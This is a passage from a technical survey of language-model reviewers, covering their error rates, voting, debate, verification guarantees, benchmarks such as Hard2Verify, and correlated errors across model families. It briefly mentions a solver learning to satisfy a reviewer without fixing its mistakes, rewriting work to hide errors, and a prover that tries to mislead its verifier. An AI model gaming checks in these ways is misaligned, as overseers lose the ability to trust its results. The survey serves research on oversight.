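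On hard problems, a smaller share of accepted solutions is correct. Suppose the solver is right 5% of the time, and a stricter reviewer accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 40 right solutions and 95 wrong ones pass, so about 30% of accepted solutions are correct. This reviewer's false accept rate is a third of the earlier one's, but it judges nineteen wrong solutions for every right one.

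Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, extend this to a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Their reviewer is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the expected output. They fitted the model to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval: 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. If the system stops at the first program that passes, these figures imply:

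| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Programs passing on this attempt that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. By the third attempt, the system has a 15% chance of accepting a correct program and a 21% chance of accepting a wrong one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

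Their experiments, which sampled repeatedly from one model at a time, are consistent with this. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they examined.

Weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because retrying can't raise a solver's accuracy above the share of its accepted work that is correct. The models are old now, but the same limit applies with any reviewer that sometimes accepts wrong work.

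A reviewer that never accepts wrong work removes the ceiling. A proof checker such as Lean comes close, as long as the formal statement matches the question. Revision can also exceed the ceiling, because when a solver sees a list of faults, its next attempt is not an independent draw and may be more likely to be right. But the solver could learn to satisfy the reviewer without fixing the mistake, which would raise the false accept rate.

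### Errors that build up over many steps

If each step of a solution has a 2% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance that 20 steps are all correct is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If a reviewer checks each step and the system repairs 80% of the errors before moving on, the error rate per step falls to 0.4%, and the chance of an error-free solution rises to 0.996²⁰, or 92%. With this review, a 100-step solution is about as reliable as a 20-step solution without it.

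This assumes that review never damages correct steps. If mistaken complaints led the solver to introduce errors into 1% of its correct steps, the chance of an error-free solution would be only 76%. The benefit of review would disappear if that rate reached about 1.6%.

A system can also correct errors by voting on each step. In MAKER, the system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, one model answers the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, then:

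chance that the step is right = pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

When each vote has a 98% chance of being correct (p = 0.98), requiring a two-vote lead cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 0.04%, which gives a 99% chance that 20 steps are all correct. A five-vote lead is enough for a 95% chance of completing a million steps without an error. The required lead grows slowly with the number of steps because each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 49 (0.98/0.02).

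The system has to vote on small steps to keep the amount of computation manageable. If each vote covered a long run of steps, two attempts would rarely match exactly, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the length of the run.

They tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, GPT-4.1-mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the new position. The system required a lead of three votes to accept an answer, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. It completed the puzzle without an error.

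This is good evidence that voting can make a very long procedure reliable, but the prompt contained the strategy and the puzzle comes divided into moves. On an open-ended problem, finding the right steps may be most of the work.

The method also needs the right answer to be more likely than any other answer at every step. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the method picks the right one in 23% of cases when it requires a lead of three, and less often when it requires a larger lead.

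Errors were not independent even on this simple, repetitive task. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there would have been no more than one or two such moves, but the researchers found many more when they kept long answers and tried to repair bad formatting. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed some of the overlap, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

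### Debate that only counts answers

Voting uses the solvers' answers as they are, while debate lets solvers change their answers after reading one another's work. *Debate or Vote* gives a theoretical reason why debate might not help. In its model, each solver has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. The solver then receives its own answer and those of the solvers it is connected to, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

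Suppose five identical solvers each start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each has a 40% chance of being right. On average, two of the five answers will be right and three will be wrong. Each solver adds these counts to its weights, giving 4 and 6 on average, so the expected chance is still 40%. A particular debate may move the solvers towards or away from the right answer, but the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*.

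The theorem requires each solver's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the solvers it reads. This holds when identical solvers all read one another, but it can fail when each solver reads only its neighbours in a line or a ring.

Voting, by contrast, can improve on the individual solvers. If five independent solvers are each right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, their majority is right 68% of the time. Debate can remove this gain from independent attempts. If a debate brought all five solvers to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, a vote afterwards would be right only 60% of the time.

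The experiments are consistent with this. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks. When all the copies read one another's answers, the average was 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that solvers count answers and ignore the arguments for them. A solver that finds a false step in another's work should give that answer less weight. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds such critiques to the model and proves that, if they favour the right answer, expected belief in that answer rises. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for solvers that weight answers by stated confidence, provided that confidence correlates with correctness. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes an earlier proof by Hu and colleagues that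 debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions.

Some models may already do better than the martingale predicts. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gave Qwen2.5-3B little advantage over voting, but the newer Qwen3-4B improved in every round.

*Debate or Vote* also includes an experiment on how much a perfect reviewer could add. Once a solver produced the right answer, the experimenters prevented it from changing that answer. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic questions was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary debate. This is an upper limit because a real system has no access to the correct answers, but it suggests that reliable checks could make debate much more accurate.

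### Guarantees that do not need independence

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows what checks would have to do to give a guarantee. The paper's approach comes from the study of interactive proofs in computer science, where a verifier with limited resources questions a much more powerful prover. Here the prover is a language model that may try to mislead, and the verifier is a person.

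The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1. In each round, it runs a check that a false claim would pass with probability at most q. If the claim passes, the reviewer divides the score by q. If the claim fails, the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable false accept rate. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability c, it uses 1 − c(1 − q) in place of q.

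By the theorem, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ. To see why, suppose q is 50%. For a false claim, the score doubles at most half the time and otherwise drops to zero, so its expected value never rises above 1. Such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

The rounds don't have to be independent, and the solver can adapt its responses as it goes, but the bound on each check must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

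Under a second theorem, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the solver responds adequately and the reviewer then checks correctly. More checks therefore protect against false claims but give true ones more chances to be rejected. In one example, a false claim passes a correctly executed check at most 20% of the time, and the reviewer starts out 98.5% reliable and becomes slightly less reliable with each round. Any review of 2 to 11 checks then keeps false accepts below 10% and false rejects below 20%.

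Several easy checks can be better than one complete check. Suppose a person must verify the product of two matrices. Multiplying them again is an exact test, but if the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, the false accept rate could be up to 6.2%. A quick randomised test catches a wrong product at least half the time. Five of these tests lower the limit on false accepts to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes at least 91.1% of the time. The figures for human reliability are assumed, not measured.

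It is hard to find checks with a known minimum chance of catching an error. If a conference schedule breaks at least one of its 100 requirements, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing the conflict. A reviewer that carries out each check correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the false accept rate down to 5%. No such minimum is known for a language model that reads a proof. Its average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't provide one, because a solver might produce exactly the kinds of errors the model misses.

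The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim. Suppose a system revises a wrong answer ten times, and each version is still wrong but has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 40% if the reviews are independent, and could be as high as 50% if they aren't. Systems that repeatedly revise and review an answer, such as Huang and Yang's, therefore need a much stricter check on each version to achieve the same overall false accept rate.

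Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also ran simulations with language models in both roles, but did not use checks that met the theorem's conditions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and Claude Haiku 4.5 as reviewer, they counted how often the reviewer accepted the solver's first answer unchanged. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it accepted 101 of 151 right answers and 7 of 47 wrong ones. The share of correct answers was 76% before review and 94% among those accepted.

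On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the same reviewer accepted 24 of 96 right answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 15% were right, compared with 19% before review. The drop could be due to chance, but the review clearly didn't help. A reviewer's error rates on one set of problems can therefore differ greatly from its error rates on a harder set. They also depend on the models. With GPT-5.5 as solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer, review raised the share of correct answers on the same questions from 42% to 59%.

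## Tests of reviewers on solutions with known errors

To measure a reviewer's false accept and false reject rates, researchers need solutions whose errors they know. They usually collect solutions from language models and pay experts to label them, though some researchers plant the errors themselves. The reviewer then judges the solutions without seeing the labels.

Experts can label every step or mark only the first error. Labelling every step takes longer and requires a rule for steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, such as Solver A's conclusion that no larger group qualifies. Marking only the first error avoids the need for such a rule but gives no information about later mistakes.

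Accuracy alone can mislead because correct steps usually outnumber faulty ones. On the biology protocols in *BioPRM* (2026), a reviewer that always answered "correct" would judge 88.53% of steps correctly, but its false accept rate would be 100%. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly judged 70.1% of steps by tool-using agents, but that accuracy could result from many combinations of false accepts and false rejects.

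Most papers therefore report two figures: the share of correct work that the reviewer accepts (the true positive rate, or TPR) and the share of incorrect work that it catches (the true negative rate, or TNR). The false reject rate is 100% minus the first, and the false accept rate is 100% minus the second. Many papers also combine the two:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50. A reviewer that accepts 98% of correct work but catches only 20% of errors scores 33, although the plain average of its two rates is 59.

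A reviewer's failure rate can't be treated as its false-accept rate when the test requires it to find the *first* error. A reviewer that rejects a flawed solution but blames the wrong step fails such a test, even though a gate would have been right to stop the solution. In *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer that could not see later steps found the first error in 49.2% of cases, blamed the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Counting every failure as a false accept would give a rate of 51%, but the real figure is probably closer to 13%.

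### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewers on solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote solutions, and the researchers kept 200. Of those, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, where a reviewer can't simply compare the final answer with a memorized one.

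The labelling took more than 500 hours. Two-thirds of the 52 annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through an initial grading, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review.

A step fails if it is wrong, lacks support, misses cases or rests on an earlier error. The labels therefore do not distinguish critical errors from justification gaps. Of the 1,860 steps, 780 fail, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout.

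The test has three tasks: judge every step, judge the whole solution, and find the first error. For the second task, a reviewer accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted language models and six process reward models, each working alone. These are the results for six of the language models, converted into false accepts and false rejects:

| Reviewer | Faulty steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Flawed solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accepted solutions that are correct |
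|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 14.3% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 19.0% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% | 11.9% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 41.1% | 2.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 79.7% | 2.4% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9% | 1.6% | 83.5% | 2.4% | 24% |

The last column can be calculated from the other rates and the 42 correct solutions. Compared with the 21% of solutions that are correct before review, GPT-5 is a very useful filter and Llama-3.3-70B makes almost no difference. False accepts are rarer for solutions than for steps because a flawed solution is rejected if the reviewer objects to any of its steps, even a correct one.

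Strong and weak reviewers differ almost entirely in how often they accept incorrect steps. The 23 language models rejected at most 16% of correct steps but accepted between 21% and 90% of incorrect ones. Their ranking as reviewers roughly matches their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may need a minimum level of solving ability.

Weaker reviewers can miss invalid inferences. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and concluded that their coefficients matched. This does not follow, since x² and x are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. The reviewer, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the error.

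The process reward models also did badly. The largest, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, accepted 78% of faulty steps.

Reviewers had more difficulty finding the first error than rejecting the solution. When asked directly for the first error, GPT-5 found it in 62.7% of flawed solutions. Its balanced F1 on this task rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the researchers asked it to judge every step and treated the first step it rejected as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, but Seed-OSS-36B lost almost twelve, so judging every step seems to help mainly strong reviewers.

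Pandit and colleagues also compared how many steps a model got right as a solver with how many it judged correctly as a reviewer. Models usually scored higher as reviewers, which they see as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, because a model that approved all its own steps would get the same score on both measures. A higher reviewing score shows only that the model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

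Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5's result. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the original step-level prompt, and it scored 85.3, against GPT-5's 85.8. With a prompt asking for a list of specific defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The figures for Opus imply that it accepted 37.5% of faulty steps and rejected about 10% of correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 with the original prompt, so the new prompt may explain its successor's low score. For example, a reviewer listing defects might leave out later steps that depend on them, although the labels count those steps as incorrect.

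How a checking system is designed can matter more than which model it uses. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares several designs for checking whether AI agents' work met 2,586 criteria. The published counts imply that GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 3% of unmet criteria and failed 2% of met ones in the best design. In the worst design, it passed about 14% of unmet criteria and failed 61% of met ones. The best design used about 29 times as much input text as the worst.

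### ProcessBench

Hard2Verify's main predecessor is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,400 labelled solutions, according to *FaithformBench* (2026), and its problems range from grade-school to olympiad level. Reviewers must find the first error in each solution or state that there is none. Pandit and colleagues estimate that only 10.3% of the problems are open-ended.

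Reviewers with high scores on ProcessBench don't score as well on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

Researchers now use ProcessBench mainly to compare small, specially trained reviewers. In the results that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, o1-mini, a model from 2024, still has the top score of 87.9, but the leading models of 2026 are not included. Their own 14-billion-parameter reviewer scored 75.8 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. On the hardest of the four problem sets, o1-mini missed the first error in 25.2% of flawed solutions and rejected 8.3% of correct ones. Wang and colleagues left ProcessBench out of their tests because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to check.

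Human labels still seem to help on this test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a reviewer trained on step labels at large scale had the best overall result, ahead of the paper's own method.

### Which errors reviewers miss

Hard2Verify does not separate types of error, so it can't show which are hardest to catch. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors in explanations of moral judgements about 400 scenes, each with a picture and a short text. They created omissions by deleting a sentence that the judgement depended on and smoothing over the gap, contradictions by reversing the meaning of such a sentence, and hallucinations by adding a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

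Six models, each working alone, caught 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the hallucinations and 30–68% of the omissions. The paper is inconsistent about which instructions produced these figures. People also missed omissions more often than contradictions. In a test where 800 participants each read one explanation, 69% of those given a contradiction noticed an error, compared with 39% of those given an omission.

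The reviewer's instructions had a large effect. Park and colleagues compared three versions:

| Instructions | Sound explanations rejected | Omissions accepted | Contradictions accepted | Hallucinations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 20% | 69% | 25% | 18% |
| Same task, with the three error types defined | 20% | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 10% | 18% | 20% |

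Defining the error types raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false rejections. Telling the reviewer to look for missing premises raised it to 90%, but the reviewer then rejected half of the sound explanations and missed more of the other errors. Designers who want this extra sensitivity might do better to use a separate reviewer to look for omissions.

Acceptance by the reviewer is also stronger evidence under some instructions than others. With the generic instructions, it multiplies the odds that an explanation is sound rather than missing a premise by only about 1.2 (0.80/0.69). The multiplier is 3.8 with the definitions and 5 with the search for missing premises.

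These rates may not apply to mathematics. Readers can disagree about whether a moral argument needs a certain sentence, and some of the deleted sentences may have seemed too obvious to state, whereas a mathematical problem has explicit conditions that a reviewer can check one by one. But omissions seem to be common in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the flaws in the six models' own explanations, omissions were the most frequent type.

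### Stronger solvers make subtler errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models review solutions by all 15, including its own. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. For each problem, reviewers saw four right and four wrong solutions by each solver where possible. To compare solvers fairly, the researchers measured error detection only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once.

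Wrong solutions were much harder to catch when they came from stronger solvers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution was correct by only 1.2. The two Qwen models' shared family may explain part of the difference, but the trend held for nearly all reviewers.

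Errors by weak solvers are easier to catch, apparently because they are more obvious, such as self-contradictions. A stronger solver is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. When a language model classified the errors, surface-level ones became less frequent as solvers improved. Hard2Verify reports a similar pattern. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers.

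False rejects depended more on the difficulty of the problem. Reviewers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on harder problems they were more likely to make a mistake and reject a correct solution. In one group of hard problems, 39.1% of false rejects involved such a mistake.

A stronger reviewer helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, reviewers' average accuracy on right and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65% as they became more capable. Review can narrow the accuracy gap between solvers. On one set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

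The study's main weakness is that it graded solutions by their final answers, so rejecting an argument like Solver B's counted as a false reject. The models are also old, and the largest effects may differ with current ones, although the trend was the same with the larger Qwen3-235B.

### Rejecting on a single objection

Most reviewers are too lenient. Telling them to be stricter can help them find more errors, but it can also make them reject more correct solutions. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B with a basic prompt found the first error in 12.8% of Hard2Verify's flawed solutions and rejected 6.0% of the correct ones. With a more critical prompt, it found the first error in 18.0% of the flawed solutions but rejected 21.4% of the correct ones.

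Majority voting does little to fix the main problem, which is missed errors. Voting among eight of these stricter reviews cut false rejects to 7.9% but raised the share of errors found only to 18.8%. Pandit and colleagues likewise got almost no improvement from majority votes among up to 16 brief reviews by gpt-oss-20B. Letting the model reason for longer in one review raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9.

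A majority vote misses errors that only a few reviews find. Suppose each review has a 30% chance of finding a certain error. If five reviews are independent, a majority will find it only 16% of the time, but at least one will find it 83% of the time.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof if any review finds an error. Huang and Yang's requirement of five passes works in a similar way. The paper tests three versions, each using repeated calls to one model:

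- The simple version reviews the whole proof several times.
- The vertical version divides the proof into sections and has a separate review concentrate on each one.
- The progressive version reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once a round finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and n rounds take at most 2ⁿ − 1.

The progressive version worked best. With three rounds, it reduced false accepts and improved balanced F1 for most models on Hard2Verify and two other sets of proofs, while false rejects rose slightly. Majority voting had almost no effect. Weaker models tended to gain more, but they also rejected more correct proofs. The results on one of the three sets deserve less weight because GPT-5 had labelled it using the same progressive method.

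Correct proofs take the most tokens to review because they normally go through every check. Even so, GPT-5-mini's results improved more per token with the simple and progressive versions than with longer reasoning in a single review.

Some of the added false rejects were justified. Huang and colleagues read 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the data set listed as correct. Nine contained critical errors that the human graders had missed, nine had minor faults, and only two of the objections were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 13 of 15 objections were baseless. Rejecting a proof on a single objection is therefore much safer with a strong reviewer, and tests with human labels may overstate how often strong reviewers are wrong.

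The rule can't help with errors that every review misses. Park and colleagues ran their test five times on a smaller set of explanations. Individual calls caught omissions 28.4% of the time. If the calls had been independent and all the omissions equally hard to spot, the five calls together would have caught 81% of them. They caught 42%. Every call caught the contradictions, so repeating the test was unnecessary for those.

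Reviews can also be combined without counting votes. In one version of Wang and colleagues' system, three copies of gpt-oss-120B separately list a solution's defects, and another model call checks the objections against the solution and merges the lists. Their juries of this kind beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points on Hard2Verify, although a single copy of gpt-oss-120B did worse than any of those models.

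### From fixed solutions to working systems

Reviewers in these tests see complete solutions. They may do worse in a system that checks each step before continuing, because the later steps do not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the reviewer blamed the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

A fixed set also leaves out solutions that a solver has rewritten to satisfy the reviewer. Rewriting can make an error harder to find instead of removing it, so the measured false accept rate may be lower than the actual rate in a system that revises its work.

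Most of these tests score the reviewer's verdict, not its explanation. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored only which steps a reviewer flagged. A reviewer can therefore get full credit for rejecting a flawed solution for a bad reason. In a multi-model system, a correct objection helps only if the solver acts on it, and a bad one might lead the solver to change a sound step. In *EngTrace* (2025), a domain expert confirmed only 7 of 15 objections that a model had raised to steps in engineering solutions with correct answers.

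A fixed test gives every mistake of the same kind equal weight. But in a multi-model system, a false lemma does no harm if the synthesiser never uses it, while one that many later steps depend on can make the final answer wrong. Similarly, a false reject may only lead to another attempt at an easy step, or it may discard the only correct solution.

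## Experiments on reviewers from the same and from different models

A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may repeat it while reviewing the solution. If Solver C skipped the discounted case because it misread the discount rule, a second call to the same model could misread the rule too and accept the answer of eight. A model with different training might read the rule correctly. This is the main argument for choosing a reviewer from another family (a series of related models, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3).

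The objection to using reviewers from a different model family is that models from different families learn from similar data and make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. This is a problem for review because most people would choose accurate models as reviewers.

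Some of this overlap may reflect hard questions. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, compared models on 27,842 questions and found that their failures overlapped substantially, but were almost uncorrelated after adjusting for each question's difficulty. A separate test with ten models still found a small dependence between families. The adjustment probably hides some shared mistakes, because it infers difficulty from the models' own results, so a misconception common to all of them would look like a hard question. The cause of the overlap doesn't change how much wrong work gets through a gate, but it does affect the remedy, because switching to a reviewer from another family can't make a hard problem easier, while a stronger reviewer might cope with it.

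### Accepting one's own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models are lenient with their own errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five data sets. Each then reviewed its own answers in a new session, and on average accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

To test whether the models simply accept nearly everything, the researchers also had every model review wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. They adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was in general and how convincing each solver's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. For a reviewer that accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means accepting about 70% of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%.

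The cause seems to be mostly repeated mistakes rather than a bias toward familiar answers. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Some of these errors would match by chance, since some questions have few possible wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues got better results from the same models by changing the check. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer, then identifies a feature of the image that would distinguish the two answers. A new session looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and a final call decides which answer the observation supports. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%, but the published figures imply that it also raised the share of right answers rejected from about 16% to 38%. Acceptance now multiplied the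 odds that an answer was right by about 1.6, up from 1.15, so the check was better but still a weak filter.

According to The Decoder, Goel and colleagues found that language models are also more lenient toward models that make similar errors, scoring them higher even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

### Gains within and across families

The broadest comparison comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic, Sudoku, science and general knowledge. In the main comparison, 21 of these models reviewed solutions by themselves, by other members of their family and by models from other families. The measure was:

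verifier gain = share of accepted work that is correct − solver's accuracy

In the earlier example of a solver that is right 40% of the time, 64% of the work the reviewer accepts is correct, so the gain is 24 points. A system would improve by this much if the solver kept trying until the reviewer accepted something. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by running up to ten attempts per problem for 144 pairs of solver and reviewer. Predicted and actual gains matched more closely as the number of attempts rose.

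Self-review gave the smallest gains, review by another model in the same family gave slightly larger ones, and review by a model from a different family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving, so another review by the same model may add little. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Consistent with this explanation, reasoning training made Qwen models worse at reviewing their own solutions and better at reviewing those of other model families.

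The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were as text. The more similar they were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted.

The design probably exaggerates the advantage of changing families, though. Verifier gain depends on how much room the solver has to improve. With the same error rates, the reviewer in the example would add 24 points to a solver that is 40% accurate but only 6 points to one that is 90% accurate. When a strong model reviews itself, the solver is always strong, but the model's average gain across families includes weak solvers. Weak solvers' mistakes are also easier to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues' adjusted odds ratios are therefore better evidence of leniency towards a model's own errors, although they come from a narrower task.

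The "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on solutions from its own model, so some pairs counted as coming from different families share much of their training.

### Whether a second model finds more errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten sets of conditions.

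Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that at least one found. Two sessions of the same model overlapped by 52–62%, compared with 37–46% for sessions of different models. Different models therefore did find somewhat different errors. The total number found is more informative for choosing a reviewer:

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
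|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by Opus 4.6, but its lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was only 4.1 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material. The two models also found the same errors more often than independent reviewers would have. Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 different errors, while independent reviews would have found about 96.

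Song lists several reasons for caution. The main comparison uses the first run of each condition, and Opus 4.6 found 56 errors in its first run but only 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0–42.7%. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Opus found. The Opus records are transcriptions without the raw output, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

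The errors in this experiment were also deliberate. The results can show which faults each model detects, but not whether Opus 4.6 misses its own accidental mistakes.

No other model was significantly better than a new session of Opus 4.6 when each gave a single review. Asking Opus 4.6 for a second review in the same session gave worse results than starting a new session, and this was the only significant difference. The best reviewer seemed to depend on the material. Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models on its own code and lowest on the tutorials, but Song did not test these differences by material for significance.

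Reviewers from other families also raised some false alarms. About 9% of their unmatched complaints seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in the text did not exist.

### Why lower correlation may not help much

Gorbett and colleagues, whose pairs of models had an average error correlation of about 0.25, also compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. Their 15 open models came from five families and had 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For this comparison, they used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They tried two kinds:

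| Probe | Models in the pair | Correlation between errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation on both probes but barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. The formula for the joint rate explains why. If both models have a false accept rate of 20%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint rate only from 9.8% to 8.2%, and a slightly less accurate partner can cancel that gain.

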